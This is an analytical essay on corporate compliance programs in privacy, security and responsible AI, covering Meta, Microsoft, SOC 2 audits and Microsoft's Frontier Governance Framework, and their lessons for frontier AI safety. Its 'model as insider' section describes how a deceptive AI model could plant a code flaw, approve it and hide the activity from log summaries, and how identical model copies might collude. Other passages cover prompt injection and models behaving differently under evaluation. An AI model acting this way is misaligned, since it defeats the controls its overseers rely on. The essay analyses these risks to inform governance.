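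Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed corporate privacy leaders in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain. Their American research started with nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. In the United States and Germany, they found that senior privacy officers influenced strategy and that specialists worked inside business units, where they could affect a product during its design. In France and Spain, where the work centered more on detailed legal formalities, privacy staff tended to have less influence.

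They credited the American result partly to vague law. The FTC may act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and a company cannot be sure what the agency will object to next. A checklist is poor protection against that uncertainty, so companies needed someone senior who could anticipate trouble and change products to avoid it. Laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches and pressure from journalists and advocates raised the stakes further.

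Edelman and Waldman blame vague law for empty programs, while Bamberger and Mulligan credit it with strong ones. They disagree partly because they interviewed different people. A respected chief privacy officer is likely to know the best of what a company does and has some reason to present it favorably. An engineer at the same company may never have met that officer, so their accounts could differ and both be accurate. The interviews didn't measure what happened to users' data, so they can't show how well people were protected.

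I expect the effect of uncertainty on any such program to depend on what is uncertain. A company that cannot predict which practices a regulator will punish has a reason to look for harms before the regulator does. But if it cannot predict the harms and knows which documents the regulator will accept, the easiest response is to produce the documents.

Under its 2012 order, Facebook was closer to the second situation, because it knew the FTC would accept an attestation against criteria the company had chosen. The 2020 order moved it toward the first situation.

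A vague law probably protects people only if the regulator examines what the company does with data as well as its program, and penalties are likely enough to matter. The privacy officer also needs the power to change or stop a product, and engineers need to hear from that officer before they finish the design. The same conditions would apply to AI developers that write their own safety frameworks.

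Protti (2025), in *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy*, reports that Meta has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019 and has applied the lessons to all its product compliance. Meta says over 3,000 employees work mainly on privacy. This is far more than the seven points at Google required, but a company can also spend heavily on symbolic compliance. How often reviewers change or stop a product is a better indication of whether a program is more than symbolic. In 2025, Meta began changing who does the reviewing.

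### Automating the reviews

In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). The reporters had obtained internal documents describing the new process. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements before launch.

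Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, human review would no longer be the default, but a person would review a project if it involved new risks or if the team wanted more feedback. Privacy teams might also lose the authority to delay launches, according to a report in The Information that EMARKETER summarized.

Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits the automated decisions. But according to the documents that Allyn and Bond saw, Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

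Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, saw room for some automation but warned against too much. Krieger said that product managers and engineers are mostly not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. Some earlier self-assessments, Krieger added, had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued that AI was unsuited to the task.

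Meta can reply that people also miss things, especially when they read hundreds of similar forms, and that software applies a rule the same way every time. Automation was also not solely Meta's idea. In 2021 Protiviti urged the company to move faster in an area that, as far as the redacted text shows, involved AI and other automated tools.

Deciding which cases are low-risk is harder. The specialist at the photo-sharing company caught a problem with the album feature that no requirement covered. An automated reviewer that compares a questionnaire with existing requirements could easily approve the feature. A person would review it only if the system detected a gap in the requirements, or if the product team asked for a review that might delay its own launch.

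In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). The trade blog Radical Compliance, in *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, puts the number at more than 100 and says the affected teams appeared to include those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. In a memo to employees, Protti wrote that replacing manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. The blog cautions that Protti referred to automation in general, so AI may not have been the main reason for the cuts.

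By March 2026, AI was a core part of Meta's risk review. Protti argued in a post that it "doesn't replace human judgment — it strengthens it" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development*). The next month, Meta presented its "AI for Compliance" work to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, at a meeting Meta had requested. The EDPS's *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026) records the topics.

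In 2023, Meta reviewed about 1,200 products and features a month. That number has since risen by half, although the newer figure also includes data practices. The company's audits of its automated decisions could show whether the quality of the reviews has kept up, if the auditors look at the products themselves. If they only compare each decision with the questionnaire, they will miss whatever the product team left out of it.

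## Security: rules for a threat that adapts

Security staff face attackers who deliberately look for gaps, whereas an accessibility problem such as pale grey text does not change in response to an audit. Attackers who find one route blocked try another, so a security rule can stop working even though everyone still follows it. This makes security the closest of the three older programs to frontier AI safety, where the model under review may also react to the review.

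Security programs are therefore designed for changing requirements. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains why Microsoft made its engineers repeat their security training every year. Within four years, integer overflows, errors in which a number outgrows the space set aside for it, had become far more important to attackers, so an engineer who was fully competent at the start needed retraining by the end. The rules also change quickly. Microsoft (2024) reports that in 2023 alone it added six requirements to its development process, retired six and substantially revised 19.

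### Where Microsoft's process came from

In the early 2000s, malicious software spread as people connected their home computers to the internet. In January 2002, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote to all employees that security should come before new features. The next month, the entire Windows division paused its normal work so its developers could focus on security, according to Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice*. Lipner and Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, write that this would have been much harder without the active support of top management.

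These emergency efforts compressed work that should have continued throughout a product's development. In July 2004, as Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company launched the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a permanent process that spread the work out. The SDL became mandatory for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for use in organizations. Some games for very young children were exempt.

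Other product teams complained that the process was too centered on Windows, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). The company kept a single process but let the requirements vary by product type. Adapting a program built for software to frontier models will probably require much bigger changes than Microsoft needed to extend its process from Windows to its other software.

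### The lifecycle in order

At Microsoft, a product team begins by asking the central security team for an advisor, called a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release. The central team is deliberately small. Its advisors help product teams solve their own security problems, so that the people writing the software remain responsible for its security.

During design, the team builds a threat model by listing what the software has to protect and every route by which someone could reach it. They then estimate how likely each attack is and choose a defense. For the fictional photo company's album feature, they have to protect the photos and their locations, which someone could reach through the app, the backup system or the links that users send to friends. A stranger might guess a link, so the company could require friends to log in. Microsoft's security team considered threat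 modeling the most valuable part of the process because it guides later coding and testing.

Some flaws are expected to survive, so the design rules reduce what an attacker can gain from them. Each part of the software gets only the permissions it needs, and features that few people use stay off by default.

Once developers start writing code, automated tools scan it for known kinds of error. Fuzz testing tools feed the program malformed input to see whether it fails. Trained developers also read the code, because the tools miss some errors.

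The launch review, called the Final Security Review, took place two to six months before release. The central team questioned the product team, rechecked bugs previously dismissed as harmless, and considered whether newly reported attacks on similar software would work on this product. For major releases, specialists also tried to break into the product (penetration testing).

Lipner and Howard nevertheless write that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". If testers find many holes, an earlier step has failed, and patching only those holes will probably leave others of the same kind. This is worrying for frontier AI, because developers have to rely on evaluations for much of the assurance that Microsoft got from design and code review. Training a model to pass the particular evaluations it failed would probably leave similar flaws too.

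After release, a response team investigates reports of new vulnerabilities, issues fixes and looks for the cause of each error. For example, it might update a scanning tool to catch the same mistake in other products. Lipner and Howard doubted that software would ever ship without vulnerabilities, partly because people keep inventing new attacks.

They report that Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins in the first year of Windows Server 2003, which went through most of the process, than in the first year of Windows 2000, which did not. They call the results encouraging but too early to be conclusive. Other differences between the two products may also have contributed to the drop. Still, this is better evidence than a count of completed forms, because outsiders were looking for flaws in both products.

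Microsoft now updates some online services several times a day, so it can't review each release months in advance. It has automated many of the checks, runs them throughout development and stores the data behind each result as evidence. An auditor then has to determine whether the checks kept working between visits.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A company that stores its data with a cloud provider usually cannot inspect the provider's security, so it asks for a SOC 2 report. In this report, an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on the provider's controls for security or related matters such as confidentiality and privacy. The report is an attestation, like the assessments of Facebook's privacy program. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria the firm uses.

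TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* describes two types of report. A type 1 report covers the controls at one point in time, and a type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period.

Suppose a provider has a rule that employees lose access to customer data within a day of leaving. The auditor judges the design by asking whether the rule would keep former staff out if everyone followed it. It might not if, for instance, it left out contractors. The auditor judges the operation by taking a list of people who left during the year and comparing each person's departure date with the date their account closed, which can reveal that managers ignored a sensible rule.

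A type 2 report contains management's description of the system, its written statement that the controls worked, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests with their results, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). The published criteria improve on the checklists Google and Facebook wrote for themselves. But the auditor still measures the controls against commitments the provider chose, and offers only "reasonable assurance" that the provider met them. Management can also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the description, a potentially serious omission for an AI lab that trains its models on another company's computers. The report is restricted to readers who know the system, such as customers and regulators, so the public seldom learns what the auditor found.

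A SOC 2 report could give good evidence about who had access to an AI lab's models over the past year, though not about what those models might do.

### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

Microsoft had used the SDL for nearly two decades when a hacking group linked to China broke into its email service. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US panel of government officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

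When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. The system signs the token with a secret key to show that it is genuine. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key created in 2016 and could make its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for company and government accounts too. The group read the mail of more than 500 people and 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

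Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace its consumer keys by hand, but stopped that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had automated the work for business accounts but not yet for consumer ones. No system alerted anyone that an old key was still in use. A type 2 examination should catch a sound control that has stopped operating, as this one had, provided that management has listed the control. The Board found that the US government's compliance rules did not consistently require good management of such keys.

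The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft's own monitoring had missed. The department had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a log of access to individual emails. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged on June 16, 2023, could have been normal, but the department's staff investigated and called Microsoft. The alert worked only because the department paid for a premium license that included the log. Microsoft could not give victims without that license the same records of what had already happened.

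Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, including theft by an insider, but still did not know by the end of the Board's review. In September 2023 it had published a post saying that the key had probably leaked in a file saved during a system crash. It soon realized that it had no evidence of such a file, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

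The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, recorded many of its tokens in a database when it issued them, so a forged token would have no matching entry. The Board quoted Gates's 2002 memo and wrote that Microsoft had drifted from it.

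Microsoft canceled the stolen key, fixed the flaw, replaced its other signing keys and strengthened its monitoring. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a multi-year overhaul of how it designs, builds and runs its cloud services, which includes the SDL. In January 2024 it disclosed that another group, which the US government ties to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. That April, Board member Joyce (2024) wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft had made a significant effort to remove outdated technology. It was still too soon to judge the results.

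The SDL governs how a company builds software, while this failure came largely from how Microsoft ran an old system. An AI lab could make the same mistake by carefully reviewing each new model but neglecting the older systems that store it.

### RAND's lessons for AI security

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at the policy institute RAND examined what AI developers could learn from existing US security rules. They compared the rules for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, classified information, defense contractors' data, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

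They found that a regime needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. It should also match its demands to each company's risk and resources, and involve the companies in writing the rules. When any of the four main elements was weak, companies complied less.

The most useful evidence for AI is about verification. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care organizations to assess their own data security, and found widespread noncompliance when it began auditing them. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Outside checks can also fail. Some of the scanners used to certify payment-card security missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with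 serious weaknesses received certificates.

Rules also become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade. Detailed rules are easy to check but can encourage box-ticking. Rules that set only a goal let companies adopt better defenses, but both they and the regulator need enough expertise to judge whether a plan would work.

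Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes produced the best security because too little data was public. Their lessons about getting companies to comply are therefore firmer than their lessons about stopping attackers. They propose three possible regimes for AI and a fourth option without binding standards. The last column gives their judgment of how much security each would achieve.

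| Approach | Who is covered | Main checks | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Developers of high-risk models | Inspections, incident reports, government penetration tests | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium-low |
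| Voluntary cooperation with government | Developers that choose to take part | No common standard to check | Low |

The government-enforced version would sort developers into tiers by how much computation they use to train their models. Those in the top tier would have to defend against foreign governments. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the regulator could halt training or deployment after severe or repeated violations. This option would place the heaviest burden on the industry.

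One sample requirement is to prevent sophisticated state attackers from stealing or tampering with a model. An inspector would struggle to confirm that a lab had met it, since even Microsoft could not work out how attackers had obtained its key. Government penetration tests would help because the testers imitate the attacker. All these proposals, though, are meant to protect models from theft, misuse and tampering, which is a different problem from a model working against its own developer.

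### What AI labs can reuse

The clearest practice to carry over is protecting model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Microsoft (2026) says that weights and training data need as much protection as source code. The Board's advice on signing keys also suits weights well. It recommended isolated storage, a log of every access, and continuous checks of those logs for unauthorized activity by insiders or outsiders.

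After Microsoft canceled the stolen key, it almost immediately saw Storm-0558 trying other ways back in. A lab cannot cancel stolen weights, which keep working on the thief's computers, so prevention matters even more for weights than for keys.

Access limits apply to AI agents as well as to employees. An agent that summarizes customer complaints doesn't need permission to change the company's code. Microsoft has added agents' identities and permissions to the SDL, and ways to shut AI systems down safely. It also warns that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones assumed by traditional SDL". Conventional software can keep commands separate from the data it processes, but a model may process both as text. An agent summarizing a web page might therefore follow an instruction hidden in it. This attack is called prompt injection, and narrow permissions limit the damage.

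Labs can also copy how software companies handle vulnerability reports. An outsider who finds a way around a model's safeguards needs somewhere to report it and someone obliged to respond. The repair may be harder than in ordinary software, because there is often no faulty line of code to correct. The lab may have to retrain the model or add a filter, then check whether a slightly different request still gets around the safeguards.

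Incident response carries over with few changes. A lab needs to know who can shut a system down, whom to notify and how to preserve evidence. It should also test its warnings in advance. Some victims of the 2023 intrusion thought Microsoft's notifications were spam and ignored them.

### When the model is the insider

A threat model treats the attacker as separate from what is being protected. It also has to assume that most of the staff and tools protecting it are trustworthy, because nobody can check everything. Neither assumption would be safe with a deceptive AI model.

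Suppose a lab uses its newest model to write software, review changes and summarize security logs. The model's weights are among the lab's most valuable assets. The model also has an account and permissions, as an employee would, and the security team relies on it. If it were deceptive, it could write a flaw into the software, approve the change and omit the resulting activity from its summary. Three controls would fail together, although the records might show that all three had operated.

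Companies are already giving models some of this work. Microsoft planned to build advanced AI models into the SDL by April 2026 to find vulnerabilities and develop fixes, according to a customer notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft Security Exposure Management Secure Now*. This could make software much safer, but it also makes a company's security depend more on the models.

A security manager could reply that insider-threat programs were built for this problem, since they assume that a trusted employee may steal data or sabotage a system. The best insider controls give each person narrow permissions, require a second person to approve dangerous actions and keep logs that the person under scrutiny cannot edit, so they do not depend on anyone's good intentions. A lab can apply all of these controls to a model. It can also go further than it could with an employee by recording everything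 the model writes and running it through the same situation thousands of times.

This reply is good on limiting access but weaker on vetting and deterrence. A background check covers years of a person's life, whereas a new model has no history outside the lab. Contractors who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison, a threat that has no obvious equivalent for a model.

Requiring a second approval also works less well when both approvers are copies of the same model. Because they had the same training, two copies could make the same harmful choice without communicating, whereas two employees would have to conspire. The second approver should therefore be a person or a substantially different model. A person, though, may be unable to keep up with the code a model produces or may miss a well-hidden flaw.

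Suspending a suspect model is also more disruptive than suspending an employee. A company can usually manage without one employee while it investigates, but a lab that suspends its main model may halt much of its own work. This would put managers under pressure to explain away a warning.

A lab can reduce all these risks by giving the model little access, but would then lose much of the benefit of using it. To justify wider access, the lab would need evidence of how the model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. Most of the evidence about a new model comes from tests, which the model may recognize as tests, whereas a background check on an employee draws on years when the person wasn't expecting one.

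## Microsoft: extending an existing program to AI

A security team can limit what a model can access, but the company still has to decide whether to release it. Microsoft makes that decision through a program it modeled on its work in privacy, security and accessibility. The program began in 2019 with fairly ordinary AI products, and in 2025 Microsoft published an additional procedure for the severe risks of frontier models. The staff, reviews and escalation routes carried over well, but the tests have been much harder to supply.

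### The hub, the spokes and the first rules

In its 2021 post, Microsoft described three groups at the hub of the program. The Office of Responsible AI sets policy and runs the governance process. The Aether Committee gives technical advice through working groups of scientists and engineers. A third group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, builds the systems that product teams use to follow the policy.

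The spokes are employees called Responsible AI Champs. Company leaders appoint them from engineering and sales teams, where they watch for problems, help colleagues assess a product's effects on people, and explain which processes apply. They resemble the specialist who reviewed the photo company's album feature, and their independence is limited in the same way.

Microsoft issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in the fall of 2019 and piloted it with 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The teams liked the examples of how AI could cause concern, but they sometimes struggled with how open-ended the Standard was. They asked for concrete requirements and criteria, more templates and tools, and a closer fit with their existing software development process. Just over a year later, Microsoft was previewing a second version that set requirements under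 specific goals and promised methods for meeting each one.

These engineers were asking for something like the accessibility guidelines, where a developer can tell when the work is finished. Waldman's research on privacy suggests this is risky, because a company that turns a broad duty into a list of tasks may come to treat completing the list as fulfilling the duty. Stating the goal next to each requirement partly guards against this, since a reviewer can then check whether a team that completed the task also achieved its goal.

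Complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, taught Microsoft its most practical lesson, that a new policy works at scale only when engineered systems and tools support it. For AI, Microsoft planned a "paved road" of tools and tested methods that teams could fit into their daily work. These were meant to save engineers from solving routine problems again, so that they had more time for new ones. Microsoft acknowledged that tools cannot do the thinking required when a team first conceives of an AI system.

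### Cases that no rule covers

Microsoft did not expect its rules to cover everything. It therefore created a separate process for what it calls Sensitive Uses. A team must report a project to the Office of Responsible AI if foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things:

1. Affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that prioritizes access to health care might.
2. Cause significant physical or psychological injury.
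3. Restrict someone's human rights, as cameras that analyze crowds in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

The office sorts and reviews the reports, and its staff deliberate when there is no precedent. Some decisions become new rules. In Microsoft's best-known example, a California police department wanted to run real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras. Microsoft decided that this use was premature and turned down the deal. A purely symbolic program would probably not have stopped it.

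The process handles unlisted harms better than a questionnaire alone would, if someone recognizes that a project meets the criteria. But the criteria focus on how people will use a product, which suits facial recognition better than it suits a model whose own behavior is uncertain.

### The program in 2026

Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). It handled just over 200 in roughly the first year and a half of the process, so the monthly pace has more than tripled. In the same 12 months, staff also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

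As at Meta, software now does some of the sorting, giving employees the requirements that apply to a product after they answer a few factual questions about it. Microsoft added quality checks to confirm that the resulting assessments fit the product. Like Meta's figures, Microsoft's counts do not show how often reviewers changed or stopped a launch.

Microsoft also rebuilt the Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed, and the company analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to see whether the new structure would last. The new Standard separates AI models, the platforms customers build on, and finished applications. Each category has core requirements that always apply, and further requirements cover particular scenarios, such as frontier models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. When a new kind of risk appears, the policy office can add or change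 a scenario without rewriting the rest.

This is a sensible response to requirements that keep changing. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI also started a program to examine new AI abilities, such as remembering earlier conversations or operating a computer, before formal policy covers them. The program gives teams provisional guidance, which can later become part of the Standard.

Agents are harder to assess. More than 30 percent of the Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and Microsoft acknowledges that evaluations of individual models and "static assessments" work less well for such systems. An agent's risk depends on which tools it can call, what permissions it has, what it remembers and how its actions combine over time, so a reviewer who approves a model may know little about the agent a customer later builds with it.

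Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, shows what a review can still accomplish. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, identified the main risks. The developers tested for them and then limited the agent to the permissions its user has. The agent also needs the user's explicit approval to send or change anything, unless the user gave that approval in the original instructions. These controls limit the damage whether the agent misunderstands a request, follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or acts badly for some other reason.

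Another case shows why compliance work has to continue after release. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving an entry in the log that customers rely on to see who did what. An auditor sampling that log would have found nothing wrong. A second logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft was able to search more than 90 million records, and it found no evidence that anyone had been harmed. It also repaired the log.

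Responsibility for this work rises through several levels of management. The Champs work with leaders in each division, who support vice presidents from every part of the business. Those vice presidents form a Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, and the program's leaders regularly brief a board committee.

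### Does assigning responsibility work better than training?

Microsoft has also invested heavily in training. More than 145,000 employees took its introductory course on responsible AI in 2020, and 99 percent have completed the latest edition of its general conduct training, which covers AI prominently. Compliance programs report figures like these because they are easy to collect, but they don't show whether training changes what a company does.

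Some of the best evidence on this comes from workplace diversity, the field in which Edelman developed the theory of symbolic compliance. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined which corporate diversity programs were followed by more women and Black people in management. They combined workforce figures that 708 private workplaces reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of which programs each workplace had adopted and when. They compared each workplace with itself over time, which removed the influence of permanent differences between employers.

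The programs took three approaches. The first made particular people responsible for results through a committee, dedicated staff or an affirmative action plan with goals. The second tried to reduce managers' bias through training and performance evaluations. The third used mentoring and networking to make women and minority employees less isolated.

Making someone responsible for diversity produced the broadest gains. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19 percent. The odds rose by about 27 percent for Black women and 12 percent for Black men. In a workplace where white women held 10 percent of management jobs, a 19 percent increase in the odds would raise their share to about 11.7 percent. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. Training and evaluations were the least effective, though training worked better in workplaces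 that had also made someone responsible.

This finding supports Microsoft's decision to appoint Champs and set up a central office instead of relying on courses. It also gives reason to be less pessimistic than Edelman, because some structures that could have been symbolic did change who became a manager. But the study was not an experiment. An employer might set up a committee when its leaders become more committed to diversity, and that commitment could account for part of the gain.

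A more important limit of the comparison with frontier AI is that a model's safety is harder to measure than diversity in management. A diversity committee can count the managers each year to see whether its efforts are working. The employer also knows how to promote someone, so the main obstacle is getting people to do it, and making someone responsible helps with that. A Champ who is responsible for the safety of a frontier model may be just as diligent and still have no reliable way to find out whether the model would deceive its users. The study is therefore a reason to expect that a responsible person will act on a bad test result, but not that the test will detect the danger.

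### A frontier model's route to release

Microsoft's procedure for severe risks is separate from the Standard but linked to it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (current edition February 2026) is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer explains how it tests frontier models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

Suppose a Microsoft team is training a model large enough to fall under the new frontier AI laws. The team first screens the model using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to test six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It does this during the main stage of training, at the end of that stage, after the further training that shapes how the model responds, and before release. Models covered by the framework then go through the screening at least every six months,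 because new tools and further training can make them more capable.

A benchmark qualifies for the screening only if the best models typically score below 70 percent. Once they score much higher, it can no longer distinguish a strong model from an exceptional one. AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, would no longer qualify, since a medium-sized Microsoft model has scored 97 percent on it. The rule keeps the screening sensitive, but it also means that Microsoft has to keep replacing its benchmarks. An accessibility auditor can compare this year's contrast ratios with those from 2018, but two generations of frontier models may be hard to compare because they were tested on different benchmarks.

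Microsoft uses the 70 percent figure to choose benchmarks, not as a pass mark for the model. It gives no score at which a model moves to the next step, saying only that any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" will do so. Because the screening measures general ability as a stand-in for danger, it could miss a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at biology. Microsoft says it intends to move toward testing for dangerous abilities directly.

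The second step, called deeper capability assessment, does test for them. Evaluators try to get the model to perform as well as it can, since a weak result may only mean that they prompted it poorly. They may train it further on the task, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together. They should put in as much effort as the attackers they worry about could. They also record their assumptions and any doubts about whether the test is valid. These doubts matter because Microsoft researchers have found that common ways of scoring such tests can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

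Outside experts sometimes run the tests or review the ones Microsoft has run. Internal experts independent of the development team decide when to involve them. The final assessment also considers how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download.

The model then receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with its usual safeguards. A high or critical rating requires further review, tighter security for the model's weights, and safety measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for abuse or releasing the model first to a small group of trusted users. The team retests the model with these measures in place. Work continues until the rating falls to medium or below, but Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment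 if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. They receive the model's risk ratings from before and after the safety measures, along with a written case for release. The case must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh it, and that customers can use the model securely. The officers must also judge whether the team made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

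Internal audit and the board oversee the framework as part of Microsoft's ordinary corporate governance. Microsoft does not specify in the document what the auditors examine or how often. Employees can report concerns anonymously.

Most of these steps resemble the review of the photo company's album feature. The procedure is better than an ordinary launch review in one respect, because testing begins while the model is still in training.

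Outside assessors were less impressed with the first edition. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Microsoft scored 18 percent, which was also the median. It scored 24 percent on governance and 7 percent on identifying risks, where it tied for last. The scores cover only what each company had committed to in writing, so they may understate the safeguards of a company that relies on other policies. The 2026 edition addresses part of the criticism by describing how Microsoft looks for new risks and models how harm could occur.

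A framework that combined the best provisions from all 12 companies would score 75 percent on governance but only 28 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can draw on other industries for governance, while methods for analyzing frontier AI risks may still be under development.

### Three sets of thresholds and two blanks

The framework's ratings depend on capability thresholds. The most important line separates models that Microsoft may release with its usual safeguards from those that need more, and the table summarizes the thresholds on either side of it.

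| Danger | Medium: usual safeguards | High: further review and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or someone with a general science education meaningful help with a known one |
| Cyberattack | Partly automates the planning of simple attacks such as phishing | Gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
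| Autonomy | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs help with complex errors | Completes a range of tasks worth several days of human work, or most coding tasks at an expert's level |
| Loss of control | None | None |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

The first three rows leave a lot to judgment. Two biologists could disagree about whether a model's help was "meaningful", but they would understand the question and could design an experiment to settle it, for instance by giving the same task to people with and without the model.

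Microsoft defines loss of control but gives no thresholds or ratings for it. The definition covers a model that undermines human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". Microsoft writes that it is researching how to evaluate models for this risk before deployment and how to set criteria for accepting it. The entry for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to distort people's beliefs or behavior at scale, is almost identical.

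To release a model, the officers must conclude that its risk is low or medium, but nobody has defined those levels for loss of control. They could rely on their own judgment or on the autonomy rating, but that rating measures capability, and a very capable model can still be easy to shut down.

The usual safeguards also fit this risk poorly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps when a user has bad intentions, but does little when the danger comes from something no user requested. Retesting may not help much either, since Microsoft reports that its researchers have found reasoning models change their behavior when they detect an evaluation.

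### One model's public record

In June 2026 Microsoft gave selected customers access to MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model built by its Microsoft AI division. The model's public documents give some idea of how much an outsider can learn about a real release.

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes 15 rounds of safety testing, in which testers tried more than 2,170 scenarios meant to draw out harmful responses, usually over 5 to 10 turns of conversation. Microsoft AI used the findings in training, and successful attacks in the priority categories fell by about 22 percent. In separate tests, attacks that adapted to the model's responses still succeeded 26.8 percent of the time, about as often as they did against two comparable models from Anthropic.

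These tests measure how well the model refuses. They do not show how much help it could give someone who gets past the refusals, which is what the framework's thresholds concern. Microsoft AI said that structured tests of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release".

That may have been entirely consistent with the framework, which covers only models above a certain size. The technical report allows a rough estimate of the computation used in training:

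computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The model uses 34.7 billion active parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, or piece of text, and it trained on 33.55 trillion tokens. These figures give an estimate of about 7 × 10^24 training operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The estimate excludes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practiced tasks and received feedback, which would add to the total.

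A reader therefore cannot tell whether the model was too small for the framework to cover, or whether Microsoft screened it and found nothing alarming. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, the short public summary of the model, gives no risk rating and refers readers to the technical report for safety information. Microsoft could have resolved the question by stating in one sentence whether the framework applied, without revealing anything sensitive.

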